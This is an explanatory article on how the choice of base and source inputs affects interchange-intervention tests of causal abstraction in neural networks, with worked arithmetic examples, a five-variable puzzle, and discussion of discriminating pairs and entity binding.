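# How the choice of base and source inputs affects tests of causal abstraction in neural networks

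## What does an interchange intervention test, and where does the choice of inputs enter?

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed description of a system and a simpler one. It holds when intervening on the system has the effects that the simpler description predicts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms neural networks have learned, use it to state and test their explanations. Anyone with a trained network's weights can write down every number it computes, but nobody can understand how the network works from those numbers alone. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, ask when a transparent algorithm counts as a faithful interpretation of the network's opaque details.

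A program that adds three numbers can start with the first two or the last two and get the same total, so matching a network's answers doesn't show which order the network uses. To find out, a researcher has to change something inside the network and watch the output. The usual way is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). The researcher picks both inputs, and a badly restricted choice can let a wrong explanation pass the test.

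### Causal models and alignments

Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others. Input variables depend on no other variable, no variable depends on the output variables, and the rest are intermediate. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant and recomputing every variable that depends on it, directly or indirectly. A neural network fits this definition. Its variables are its activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output), and its weights supply the mechanisms. A two-line algorithm also fits, so a researcher can perform matching interventions on the network and the algorithm and compare the results.

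A high-level model is the small model proposed as an explanation of the network. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it perfectly summed three whole numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. One high-level model for this task has an intermediate variable P = X + Y and an output P + Z. In the other six, P is Y + Z, X + Z, one of the three numbers alone, or the complete sum. All seven models give the right total on all 1,000 possible inputs, so we cannot choose between them by looking at the network's ordinary answers.

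None of these is a claim about GPT-2 until an alignment connects P to a place in the network. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2023 preprint, gives the current formal definition. An alignment divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable plus a leftover group that the abstraction ignores. For each high-level variable, it also includes a map that translates the state of its group into a value of that variable. Pîslar and colleagues aligned P with a subspace of 64, 128 or 256 dimensions in the output of a single layer, which holds 768 numbers for each of the six tokens in the prompt. A subspace is a set of directions, each of which may mix many neurons. Rotating the coordinates turns those directions into variables, so the definition applies to them.

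### One swap, step by step

The base is (4, 2, 8), which sums to 14, and the source is (2, 9, 7), which sums to 18. The hypothesis is that some subspace at layer 7 holds P = X + Y.

1. Run the network on the source and record what the subspace holds.
2. Run the network on the base. At layer 7, overwrite the subspace with the recorded value and leave the other activations as they are.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and read off the answer.
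4. Do the same to the high-level model. P is 6 on the base and 11 on the source, so 11 replaces 6, and the output mechanism adds the base's own Z: 11 + 8 = 19.

The number 19 is the counterfactual label. It is the correct sum of neither input, so a network that is merely good at addition has no reason to produce it from the prompt "4+2+8=". If the patched network does answer 19, then on this pair the subspace acts as a store for X + Y. An answer of 14 would suggest that the overwriting made no difference, and 18 that the source's whole answer came across with the patch. (The example is from Pîslar and colleagues, with one correction. They print the source as (3, 9, 7), whose first two numbers sum to 12. Their values of 11, 18 and 19 are right for a source that begins with 2.)

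*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper by Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts, introduced the method as a test of causal abstraction. Pîslar and colleagues credit the swap itself to two 2020 papers, one by Geiger, Richardson and Potts and one by Vig and colleagues, and the argument for using it to the 2021 paper. The theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions a researcher should try. A researcher could write 256 arbitrary numbers into the subspace, but nobody would know which value of P those numbers represented, so there would be no label to compare the output with. With a state copied from a source run, the explanation specifies the value. If X + Y is 11 on the source and the explanation is right, the copied state must represent 11.

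The drawback of this solution is that choosing interventions now means choosing inputs. The source determines which value is inserted, and the base determines the context in which the network uses it, here Z = 8.

One pair settles very little, so researchers run many and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of base and source pairs $(b, s)$,

$$\mathrm{IIA}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\left[\,\mathcal{N}_{P\leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{P\leftarrow s}(b)\,\right]$$

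Here $\mathcal{N}_{P\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on the base when the place aligned with P is set to the value it takes on the source, and $\mathcal{H}_{P\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the counterfactual label. The bracket is 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise, so IIA is the share of pairs in $\mathcal{D}$ on which they agree.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses training to find the right subspace. The researcher picks a layer and a number of dimensions $k$, and represents the candidate subspace by a matrix $\mathbf{R}$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The swap replaces the base's activations $\mathbf{h}_b$ with $\mathbf{h}_b + \mathbf{R}(\mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_b)$, which removes the base's component along those directions and inserts the source's. Gradient descent then adjusts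 $\mathbf{R}$, with the network's weights frozen, to bring the patched outputs as close as possible to the counterfactual labels, so DAS fits the alignment to the particular base-source pairs used in training.

### From every intervention to a list of pairs

The exact definition asks for far more than a high IIA. In *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ is a constructive abstraction of a network $\mathcal{L}$ under an alignment when

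$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{i})\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that the alignment can translate. "Solve" stands for the complete set of values that a model's variables settle into, $\tau$ translates network states into high-level states, and $\omega$ translates interventions. One can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and carry it out on the high-level model. The two routes have to end in the same place.

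The condition must hold for every intervention. Feeding the network an input is an intervention on its input variables, so the condition covers all inputs. It also covers internal values that no input would produce, provided the alignment assigns them a meaning. The equation compares whole states, including intermediate variables, whereas IIA compares only final outputs.

A single failure breaks the exact relation, and explanations of real networks usually fail somewhere, so the theory also has an approximate version. As Pîslar and colleagues describe it, this version adds a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that aggregates the results. IIA is one instance of it. The choice of inputs enters through the probability distribution, which the theory leaves open. In an IIA experiment, this is the pair distribution, the rule by which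 the researcher draws bases and sources.

On a small enough task, a researcher can test every pair of inputs instead of sampling. The 1,000 addition problems form 999,000 ordered pairs of distinct inputs, and Pîslar and colleagues evaluated their high-level models on all of them. They stored the results as a graph with one node per input. The line between two inputs has weight 1 if the swap passes in both directions, 0.5 if it passes in one, and 0 if it passes in neither. Testing every pair is impossible for language in general. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a language model can take any finite string as input, and there are infinitely many of these.

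Even the complete graph covers less than the exact definition, because every value it tests comes from a run on some input. Sutter and colleagues call such interventions input-restricted, and they describe the correspondingly weaker form of abstraction as the one practitioners typically use. Their definition is recursive, so it also allows values from runs that were themselves patched. For example, a researcher might patch an early layer during the source run using a third input, then copy the resulting value of a later layer into the base run. That value counts as input-restricted, although possibly no single input would have produced it. Geiger and colleagues call this construction a recursive interchange intervention. The restriction excludes vectors that no chain of runs and swaps can produce.

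Some recent work builds the restriction into the definition of abstraction. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Under its definition, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree under the swap for every input pair in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. IIA is the proportion of pairs in $\mathcal{D}$ on which they agree.

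This definition matches exactly what the experiment checks, but it makes the claim relative to $\mathcal{D}$. The same network, high-level model and alignment can satisfy the definition on one dataset and fail it on a larger one. In the extreme case where $\mathcal{D}$ pairs each input only with itself, the swap changes nothing, so any high-level model that gets the task right receives a score equal to the network's ordinary task accuracy.

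### What goes into the set of pairs

Before any swap, the researcher chooses the input support, which is the set of inputs that can occur. For the addition task, each input is three numbers from 1 to 10 in one fixed format. Feucht and colleagues use one question template per task and allow offsets up to twice the length of the cycle, which gives 98 prompts about weekdays, 288 about months and 1,152 about hours. They also include 10,000 ordinary additions. They acknowledge that the study excludes questions that count backwards, such as four months before July.

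When the inputs are sentences, the researcher has to write or collect them, and a template usually limits what they can be. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, the language model reads a text in which one of two named people gives or says something to the other, and has to predict the recipient's name. In an example from Sutter and colleagues, the correct continuation of "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" is "Juana". The high-level model that Sutter and colleagues test on this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

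The choice of inputs also enters when researchers sample pairs. Feucht and colleagues sampled 4,096 random pairs for each task, trained DAS on 3,584 of them and kept 512 for testing. A sample of that size covers much more of the possible pairs in some tasks than in others. Llama answers about 70 of the weekday prompts correctly, which form only 4,830 ordered pairs, while the additions it gets right form more than 94 million.

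Researchers can also pair bases with sources by a rule, such as requiring that they differ in the variable under test. In the X + Y + Z task, two inputs drawn at random have the same value of X + Y about 6.7 per cent of the time. For such a pair, the counterfactual label is the base's own total, so even a subspace with no influence on anything would pass. Discarding these pairs makes the test harder, although its formula and name stay the same.

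Feucht and colleagues also drew their pairs only from prompts that Llama answers correctly. This is sensible, because a wrong answer after a swap is little evidence about the alignment if the network was already getting the question wrong. But the filter changes the mix of questions. Llama is right on every months prompt whose answer falls within the same year and on 55 per cent of those that run past December, so filtering raises the share of same-year prompts from 23 per cent to about 35 per cent. The filter also discards useful evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied internal states from wrongly answered months prompts into plain addition problems, Llama gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases, which suggests that it often adds correctly and then fails to convert the sum into a month.

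The score doesn't show how the inputs were chosen. Feucht and colleagues report a test IIA of 93.4 per cent for the starting month, and the figure would take the same form with any other template, sampling method or filter. Because IIA is an average, it also doesn't show where the failures are. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an IIA of 70 per cent means that the explanation is mostly right or whether it could be completely misleading. On their addition task, that figure could come from failures scattered evenly over all 1,000 inputs, or from 837 inputs that pass in every combination with one another and 163 that fail with every partner.

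Early work, including the 2021 paper, avoided the problem by looking for the largest set of inputs on which the relation holds without exception. Pîslar and colleagues found that too rigid, because one failed swap counts as total failure, so their graph also allows any threshold below a perfect score. The threshold matters a great deal. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a logic task with 64 possible inputs and searched for the largest set of inputs on which each high-level model reached a required IIA. Every high-level model covered all 64 inputs when the required IIA was 0.8, but several of them covered half or fewer when it was a perfect score.

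## How can a wrong explanation pass on every input tested?

A high-level model can misdescribe the computation and still make the right prediction on every tested input if those inputs always agree in some respect. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with five variables and two possible inputs, in which the explanation names the wrong input variable as the cause of the output.

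### Two input variables that are always equal

The low-level model $\mathcal{L}$, which plays the part of the network, has input variables $X_1$ and $X_2$, intermediate variables $X_3$ and $X_4$, and an output $X_5$. Each takes the value 0 or 1. The post presents the model as a diagram, and its worked values fit these mechanisms:

$$X_3 = X_1,\qquad X_4 = X_2,\qquad X_5 = X_3$$

The output is therefore a copy of $X_1$, passed through $X_3$. $X_2$ affects only $X_4$, and nothing depends on $X_4$.

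The input support contains only (0,0) and (1,1), so $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal. The high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ is a chain in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$. It would be a fair summary of $\mathcal{L}$ if $Y_1$ stood for $X_1$. The post's author lets $Y_1$ stand for $X_2$ instead, so the translation from low-level to high-level states is

$$\tau(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4,x_5) = (x_2,\,x_3,\,x_5)$$

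On this reading, $\mathcal{H}$ attributes the output to a variable that has no influence on it.

The post's abstraction condition covers interventions on intermediate variables. For every such intervention $i$ on $\mathcal{H}$, there must be a matching intervention $\mathrm{Imp}(i)$ on $\mathcal{L}$ such that

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Imp}(i)}(x_1,x_2)\big) = \mathcal{H}_i(x_2)\quad\text{for both inputs } (0,0) \text{ and } (1,1)$$

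Setting $Y_2$ to a value corresponds to setting $X_3$ to the same value, and leaving one model unchanged corresponds to leaving the other unchanged. With two inputs, this gives six cases to check.

| Input | Intervention | $\mathcal{L}$ computes $(X_1,\dots,X_5)$ | Translated $(X_2,X_3,X_5)$ | $\mathcal{H}$ computes $(Y_1,Y_2,Y_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | none | (0,0,0,0,0) | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
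| (0,0) | $X_3$ and $Y_2$ set to 0 | (0,0,0,0,0) | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
| (0,0) | $X_3$ and $Y_2$ set to 1 | (0,0,1,0,1) | (0,1,1) | (0,1,1) |
| (1,1) | none | (1,1,1,1,1) | (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) |
| (1,1) | $X_3$ and $Y_2$ set to 0 | (1,1,0,1,0) | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) |
| (1,1) | $X_3$ and $Y_2$ set to 1 | (1,1,1,1,1) | (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) |

The last two columns agree on both the intermediate variable and the output in every row, so $\mathcal{H}$ meets the post's condition for a valid abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ on this support.

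On input (1,0), the low-level model computes (1,0,1,0,1), which translates to (0,1,1). The high-level model starts from $Y_1 = 0$ and predicts (0,0,0), so it gets the output wrong. It also fails on (0,1), where it predicts 1 but the output is 0.

IIA shows the same pattern. If we copy $X_3$ from a source into a base, the output becomes the source's $X_1$, while the counterfactual label is the source's $X_2$. If we test only (0,0) and (1,1), the two values agree on all four ordered pairs (counting an input paired with itself), so IIA is 100 per cent. If we test all four possible inputs, the values agree on only eight of the 16 ordered pairs, those whose source has $X_1 = X_2$. IIA then falls to 50 per cent for the same network and explanation, because we tested more inputs.

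A sentence template can easily produce this situation by accident. Suppose a researcher studying the indirect object identification task wrote every prompt with the recipient named first. The rules "output the first name" and "output the name of the person who isn't the giver" would then produce the same answer on every prompt.

### Intervening on the input variable itself

The post's condition leaves out interventions on $Y_1$, and one of those would reveal the error. Setting $Y_1$ to 1 in $\mathcal{H}$ also changes $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ to 1. If $Y_1$ stands for $X_2$, the matching intervention in $\mathcal{L}$ sets $X_2$ to 1. Starting from (0,0), this leaves $X_3$ and $X_5$ at 0. The translated state is therefore (1,0,0), but the explanation predicts (1,1,1).

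But $\mathcal{L}$ is now running with $X_1 = 0$ and $X_2 = 1$, which is the input (0,1) that the researcher had excluded. To stay within the support, we have to change $X_1$ and $X_2$ together. The output then changes as $\mathcal{H}$ predicts, but the change in $X_1$ causes it.

The post's author claims that the formal definition in the 2025 journal paper by Geiger and colleagues has the same weakness. Whether it does depends on how one writes the alignment. The definition allows the maps in an alignment to be partial. A map must give each high-level value at least one low-level counterpart, but it can leave some low-level values without a high-level meaning. Suppose the group for $Y_1$ contains both $X_1$ and $X_2$, and its map assigns a meaning only to (0,0) and (1,1). The definition then does not constrain (1,0), and $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies it exactly.

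If the group for $Y_1$ instead contains only $X_2$, and the abstraction ignores $X_1$, then setting $X_2$ by itself counts as an intervention on $Y_1$, and the condition fails. The exact definition therefore rejects the claim that $X_2$ alone drives the output, but to do so it requires an input from outside the support.

With both variables in one group, it's not clear that the passing alignment implies anything about $X_2$. On (0,0) and (1,1), "take the value of $X_1$" and "take the value of $X_2$" are the same function, so the map that passes does not favour either variable. Any claim about $X_2$ comes from the person interpreting the map. The post's author invites readers to treat the two inputs as a single node if they prefer, and on that reading the mathematics is correct. There is still a real danger of reading too much into the result, since people usually want an explanation to show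 which part of the input matters.

Researchers who use interchange interventions normally derive the map for an intermediate variable instead of writing it by hand. They take the network's state on each input to represent the high-level variable's value on that input. Geiger and colleagues warn that the abstraction fails if two inputs produce the same network state but different values of the high-level variable. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) don't conflict in this way. Adding (1,0) creates a conflict, because $X_3$ is 1 on both (1,0) and (1,1), but $Y_2$ is 0 on (1,0) and 1 on (1,1), so the derivation fails before anyone performs a swap.

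### What a pass on one set of pairs implies about another

An explanation passes perfectly on a set of pairs when it gives the right prediction for every pair in the set. It then also passes perfectly on every subset, but a perfect pass on a subset doesn't imply a perfect pass on the whole set. In the puzzle, the explanation passes on all four pairs in a subset but fails on eight of the 16 pairs in the whole set.

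Removing pairs from a test can't lower a perfect score, but it can make an imperfect score perfect by removing the only failures. An IIA below 100 per cent can rise or fall when pairs are removed. If a test covers a quarter of the possible pairs and every one passes, the IIA on all possible pairs could be anywhere from 25 to 100 per cent.

Testing many pairs does not by itself rule out a wrong explanation. In the addition task from the previous section, 100 inputs have X = Z, such as (4, 2, 4), and they form 9,900 ordered pairs of distinct inputs. Suppose the network computes X + Y first and then adds Z, but a researcher who tests only these pairs believes that it starts with Y + Z. After a swap, the network's answer is the source's X + Y plus the base's Z, while the researcher expects the source's Y + Z plus the base's X. Because X and Z are equal in every base and every source, the two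 answers match on all 9,900 pairs. But with the earlier base (4, 2, 8) and source (2, 9, 7), the network answers 19 and the researcher expects 20.

Pairs in which base and source are the same input are even weaker tests, because the swap changes nothing. Suppose someone aligns $Y_2$ with $X_4$, which has no effect on the output. Every input paired with itself passes, so a test restricted to these pairs would score the alignment at 100 per cent. But if we copy $X_4$ from (1,1) into (0,0), the output stays at 0 while the explanation predicts 1, and the opposite swap fails too.

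This failure occurs inside the support, so a test can detect some mistakes even when the inputs are equal. The values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ go to separate intermediate variables, and a swap can change one without changing the other. The post's explanation passes because it correctly places $Y_2$ at $X_3$ and is wrong only about which input $X_3$ reads.

A wrong explanation can pass even when every possible pair of inputs is tested, if the test compares only outputs, as IIA does. Erik and co-authors give an example in an Alignment Forum post that compares causal abstraction with two related methods. If a network's output is constant, a high-level model with the same constant output can include any intermediate steps and still reach 100 per cent IIA. They note that a perfect IIA does guarantee a valid abstraction when the high-level model has only one intermediate variable left, but not when it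 has several.

Another example is a network that runs several copies of the same computation and outputs the majority answer. A wrong explanation that assigns a different job to each copy can pass if the researcher replaces only one copy's value at a time. The researcher can catch the error by replacing several copies' values at once, but not by adding inputs.

### No finite set of inputs guarantees the next one

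In the comments under the puzzle, one reader asks whether it reveals anything specific to causal abstraction. The reader argues that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs, and that for any finite set of inputs, one can construct a network that matches the explanation on those inputs but differs from it on others.

The reader's construction attaches a serial number to each of the $n$ tested inputs. If the serial number is $n$ or lower, the new network ignores it. If the serial number is higher, the network adds 1 to all its values. The explanation is therefore valid on all $n$ tested inputs but fails on a copy of the first input with serial number $n+1$.

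The post's author replies with a version that needs only one input variable and one output variable, both ranging over the natural numbers. Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ is a valid abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ on the inputs 1 to $n$. Build a second model $\mathcal{L}^+$ by changing the output mechanism alone:

$$F^{+}_{\mathrm{out}} = \begin{cases} F_{\mathrm{out}} & \text{if the input is between } 1 \text{ and } n\\[2pt] x & \text{if the input is } n+1 \text{ or more}\end{cases}$$

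Here $F_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the output mechanism of $\mathcal{L}$, and $x$ is any number that does not translate into the output that $\mathcal{H}$ predicts for $n+1$. The author assumes that such a number exists. $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{L}^+$ give the same outputs on all the tested inputs and after every swap of intermediate values between them, because the new rule depends on the base input and is inactive when that input is $n$ or lower. On $n+1$, the explanation predicts the wrong output for $\mathcal{L}^+$.

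In the addition task, a network could add correctly when all three numbers are between 1 and 10 and output 0 otherwise. All 999,000 pairs in the exhaustive test would give the same results as before. The test would be complete for the 1,000 inputs but provide no guarantee about other inputs, such as 11 + 2 + 3.

The post's author accepts all this and finds it unsurprising. Only an assumption can rule out networks like $\mathcal{L}^+$, and the author thinks interpretability researchers should work harder to find assumptions that would justify their methods.

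One candidate is simplicity. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, observe that researchers tend to propose simple, general algorithms, and that effective learners may favour the same kind of solution. They cite evidence that neural networks learn in ways consistent with compression, and suggestive evidence that networks start to generalise when algorithmic structure replaces memorised answers. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who found that locating causal variables inside a language model helps to predict its behaviour on variants of a task. This evidence about what trained networks tend to be like makes an arbitrary extra rule like the one in $\mathcal{L}^+$ less likely, but does not rule it out.

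However, simplicity does not help with the original puzzle, because "the output copies $X_1$" and "the output copies $X_2$" are equally simple. If a network has trained only on inputs where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are equal, the training data do not favor either variable. A researcher who assumes that networks are simple can set $\mathcal{L}^+$ aside and still pick the wrong variable.

### Is a restricted explanation merely limited, or false?

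The post distinguishes a system's extensional properties (which outputs go with which inputs) from its intensional properties (how it computes them). This distinction answers the most natural defence of the high-level model, which is that the model was only ever about (0,0) and (1,1), where it gives the right answers, and so shouldn't be called wrong because of (1,0). Mechanistic interpretability is supposed to discover how a network computes its outputs. If researchers examine a network and find that it adds its two inputs, they can predict its answer to a sum that nobody has tried. Someone who believes that $X_2$ produces the output will make a wrong prediction when $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ.

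Networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on examples that an adversary can easily construct. As a compromise, one commenter proposes allowing explanations of this typical behaviour as long as each one states the conditions under which it holds. The high-level model in the puzzle would then have to state the condition $X_1 = X_2$.

The author agrees that the condition is enough to make the predictions correct, but denies that it makes $\mathcal{H}$ a good mechanistic explanation, even on the two inputs where the condition holds. On this view, the failure on (1,0) is evidence that $\mathcal{H}$ already explained (0,0) incorrectly.

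The extra rule in $\mathcal{L}^+$ is inactive on the tested inputs, and the explanation may correctly describe what happens there. It fails on $n+1$ because of a different mechanism, so it is reasonable to call the explanation true, but only up to $n$. The puzzle has no second mechanism, since $X_3$ reads $X_1$ in the same way on (0,0) and (1,0), and an explanation that names $X_2$ is therefore wrong on both inputs.

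The commenter's position is strongest when the task is narrow. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that if we want to explain only one precisely specified mapping from inputs to outputs, it is hard to see what more we could demand than an abstraction that supports manipulation and control. They add that researchers are rarely in this situation, because they observe a small sample of a system's behaviour, and tasks are open-ended and often vaguely specified.

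Their example is a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child fails when arrows replace the faces, they would conclude that the child's internal state represents, at best, sameness within some limited domain. They narrow the explanation to fit the evidence, much as the commenter suggests.

Explanations that fail outside their domain can even be useful. Erik describes a method called mechanistic anomaly detection, which learns an explanation of a network on normal inputs and then checks whether it still holds on a new one. A failure signals that something unusual is happening inside the network. An explanation that also covered the unusual mechanism would still hold, so the method would miss the anomaly. Yet Erik admits being confused about which mechanisms count as important for the output when the aim is only to explain behaviour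 on some distribution. If a network contains two copies of a circuit and averages their results, it isn't obvious whether an explanation of its behaviour on actual inputs has to mention both.

The condition $X_1 = X_2$ limits which explanations the inputs can support. To show that $X_2$ rather than $X_1$ determines the output, one has to vary $X_2$ while holding $X_1$ fixed, which the condition rules out. The two inputs support only the weaker claim that the output equals the value $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. That claim is true, and the commenter is right that such limited explanations deserve a place. The claim that the output comes from $X_2$ is false even on (0,0) and (1,1), so adding the condition doesn't make it true.

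The post goes further and presents the puzzle as a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction as a route to mechanistic understanding. That seems too strong a criticism of the exact definition, which rejects $X_2$ once the alignment assigns only that variable to $Y_1$, but it is a fair criticism of tests that stay within a fixed input support. With five variables, anyone can see from the wiring that $X_3$ depends on $X_1$. A language model's weights are rarely so easy to read, so the practical way to find out is to run an input on which the two variables differ.

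## Which input pairs can tell rival explanations apart?

The input (1,0) settles the puzzle about the two equal inputs because the rival explanations predict different outputs for it. For interchange interventions, the equivalent is a discriminating pair, which is a base and a source for which two rival explanations predict different outputs. On any other pair, both explanations pass or both fail, so running more of those pairs can't separate them.

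Suppose A and B are explanations of the same place in the network, and $\delta$ is the share of discriminating pairs in the test set $\mathcal{D}$. Then

$$\big|\mathrm{IIA}_A(\mathcal{D}) - \mathrm{IIA}_B(\mathcal{D})\big| \le \delta$$

If A is exactly right, it scores 100 per cent and B, the false explanation, scores $1-\delta$. B's score then depends only on which pairs the researcher ran.

### X + Y against Y + Z

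Suppose a subspace at layer 7 of the addition network holds Y + Z, but a researcher believes it holds X + Y. The base is (4, 2, 8). With the source (2, 9, 7), the researcher expects 11 + 8 = 19, as in the first section. The intervention inserts the source's Y + Z, which is 16, and the network adds the base's X and outputs 20, so the hypothesis fails. With the source (4, 9, 8), the false hypothesis passes because the researcher expects 13 + 8 and the network computes 17 + 4, which are both 21.

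The table gives the answer after a swap into (4, 2, 8) for each of the seven high-level models from the first section.

| What the subspace holds | Source (2, 9, 7) | Source (3, 9, 7) | Source (4, 9, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Y | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Z | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| X + Y | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Y + Z | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| X + Z | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| X + Y + Z | 18 | 19 | 21 |

With the source (2, 9, 7), each of the seven models gives a different answer, and none gives 14, which is the answer if the swap does nothing. If the first number is 3 instead of 2, X + Y and Y + Z give the same answer. Pîslar and colleagues print (3, 9, 7) by mistake, so the pair in their worked example doesn't distinguish those two models. The source (4, 9, 8) only separates the models in which P includes Y from those in which it doesn't.

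To see which pairs discriminate in general, write the base as $(x, y, z)$ and the source as $(x', y', z')$. The X + Y model predicts $x' + y' + z$, and the Y + Z model predicts $x + y' + z'$. The $y'$ cancels, so the two predictions agree exactly when

$$x' - x = z' - z$$

If the researcher changes only Y between base and source, both differences are zero. The false hypothesis then scores 100 per cent. Now suppose the researcher draws all six digits uniformly and independently from 0 to 9. A difference of $d$ arises in $10 - |d|$ of the 100 possible ways, so the chance that the two differences coincide is

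$$\sum_{d=-9}^{9}\left(\frac{10-|d|}{100}\right)^2 = \frac{670}{10{,}000} = 6.7\%$$

The same false hypothesis about the same network now scores 6.7 per cent. Using numbers from 1 to 10 gives the same figure, because only the differences between the numbers matter.

Minimal pairs, in which the base and source differ in only one respect, can be the least informative pairs in a test. A pair that differs only in Y can't help a researcher choose between X + Y and Y + Z, because both include Y. Such a pair is suitable for testing whether the subspace carries Y, since the researcher changes only Y and can attribute any effect to that change.

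Whether a pair can tell rival explanations apart depends on which of the three numbers the researcher varies. If only X changes, the X + Y model predicts a new answer and the Y + Z model predicts the old one, so every pair discriminates and the false hypothesis scores zero. Each of the seven models includes a different selection of the three numbers, so pairs that vary only X, only Y and only Z would together separate all seven. The researcher would have to keep the three scores separate, though, because the false hypothesis in our example scores 0, 100 and 0 per cent, which averages to an unremarkable 33.

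Random sampling works well here because X + Y and Y + Z disagree on almost every input pair, but some rivals disagree only rarely. For example, a subspace might hold X + Y but be unable to represent any number above 19. It would differ from plain X + Y only when the source's first two numbers are both 10, which happens for one random source in 100. The plain X + Y hypothesis would score 99 per cent on random pairs, and a researcher who suspected the limit would have to deliberately choose sources that start with two 10s.

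An input pair can distinguish between two explanations only if both concern the same place in the network. Pîslar and colleagues let DAS find a separate subspace for each causal model, and up to layer 4 they could locate X, Y and Z individually. These results don't conflict, because one layer can hold the three numbers in different subspaces. From layer 5, the partial sums had intermediate scores, and X + Y scored highest of the three. The researchers suggest that this is because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has access to X but not Z when it processes Y. By layer 11, they could locate only the complete sum.

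The complete sum passed perfectly at every layer, but this is only weak evidence about how the network computes its answer. The counterfactual label for the complete sum is always the source's own total, so any subspace that carries everything the answer depends on will pass. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call the complete sum the trivial model.

### Rivals that pass together

Sometimes, if one explanation succeeds, another must succeed too. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks to memorise and repeat up to nine random tokens. These networks read one token at a time and keep a single running state. One hypothesis was that the final state stores each token in its own subspace, and another was that it stores overlapping pairs of neighbouring tokens.

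To construct a test for single tokens, they started with a random sequence as the expected output and selected each position with a probability of one half. They made the base by replacing the tokens at the selected positions with random ones, and the source by doing the same at all the other positions. If the hypothesis is right, copying the subspaces for the selected positions from source to base should make the network output the original sequence. As long as the selection includes some positions but not all, the network is very unlikely to produce that sequence if the copying has no effect or transfers the source's whole state.

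Testing neighbouring pairs took more care, because each token in the middle of a sequence belongs to two stored pairs. Changing several tokens would have meant replacing most of the state at once, which Csordás and colleagues thought would make the test artificially easy, so they changed one token at a time and kept its neighbours the same in both inputs.

In networks with a state of 1,024 numbers, the single-token and neighbouring-pair hypotheses both scored 100 per cent. Csordás and colleagues argue that success with single tokens entails success with neighbouring pairs, so the pair score is no evidence that these networks store pairs. The network with 256 numbers is informative because single tokens scored 18 per cent and neighbouring pairs 97 per cent. A researcher who tested only pairs would have seen nearly the same result at both sizes.

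### Three explanations of entity binding

To answer questions about the sentence "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", a language model has to keep track of who loves what. Researchers call this binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports that the prevailing view was that models use position. On this view, a model asked who loves pie locates pie in the second group and retrieves the name from that group.

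Tests with two or three groups supported this view. Two earlier studies with seven groups also found a positional mechanism, but it predicted the models' behaviour poorly. Short lists are a weak test because, with two groups, every group is at one end of the list, where the positional mechanism works best. Two groups also allow only two answers, so no input pair can make three explanations each predict a different answer. That requires at least three groups, and a fourth is needed to leave a separate answer for a swap that has no effect.

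Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three explanations, each with one intermediate variable. In the positional mechanism, the model stores the number of the group that the question is about. In the lexical mechanism, it stores the entity named in the question and retrieves whatever is bound to it. In the reflexive mechanism, it stores a pointer to the answer itself. This mechanism works only if the answer appears in the text.

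The reflexive mechanism works around a limit of language models, whose attention can only look backwards. When a model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't reached "tea", so it can't store information about tea at the "Tim" token for the question "Who loves tea?" to match. The "tea" token comes later, so it can hold a pointer back to Tim.

Changing only the question and keeping the text is a natural way to make a pair, and it separates none of the mechanisms. Suppose the text lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea. The base asks what Tim loves and the source asks what Ann loves. The source's group number is 1, its named entity is Ann and its answer is ale. All three values lead to ale when put into the base, so every mechanism gives the same answer.

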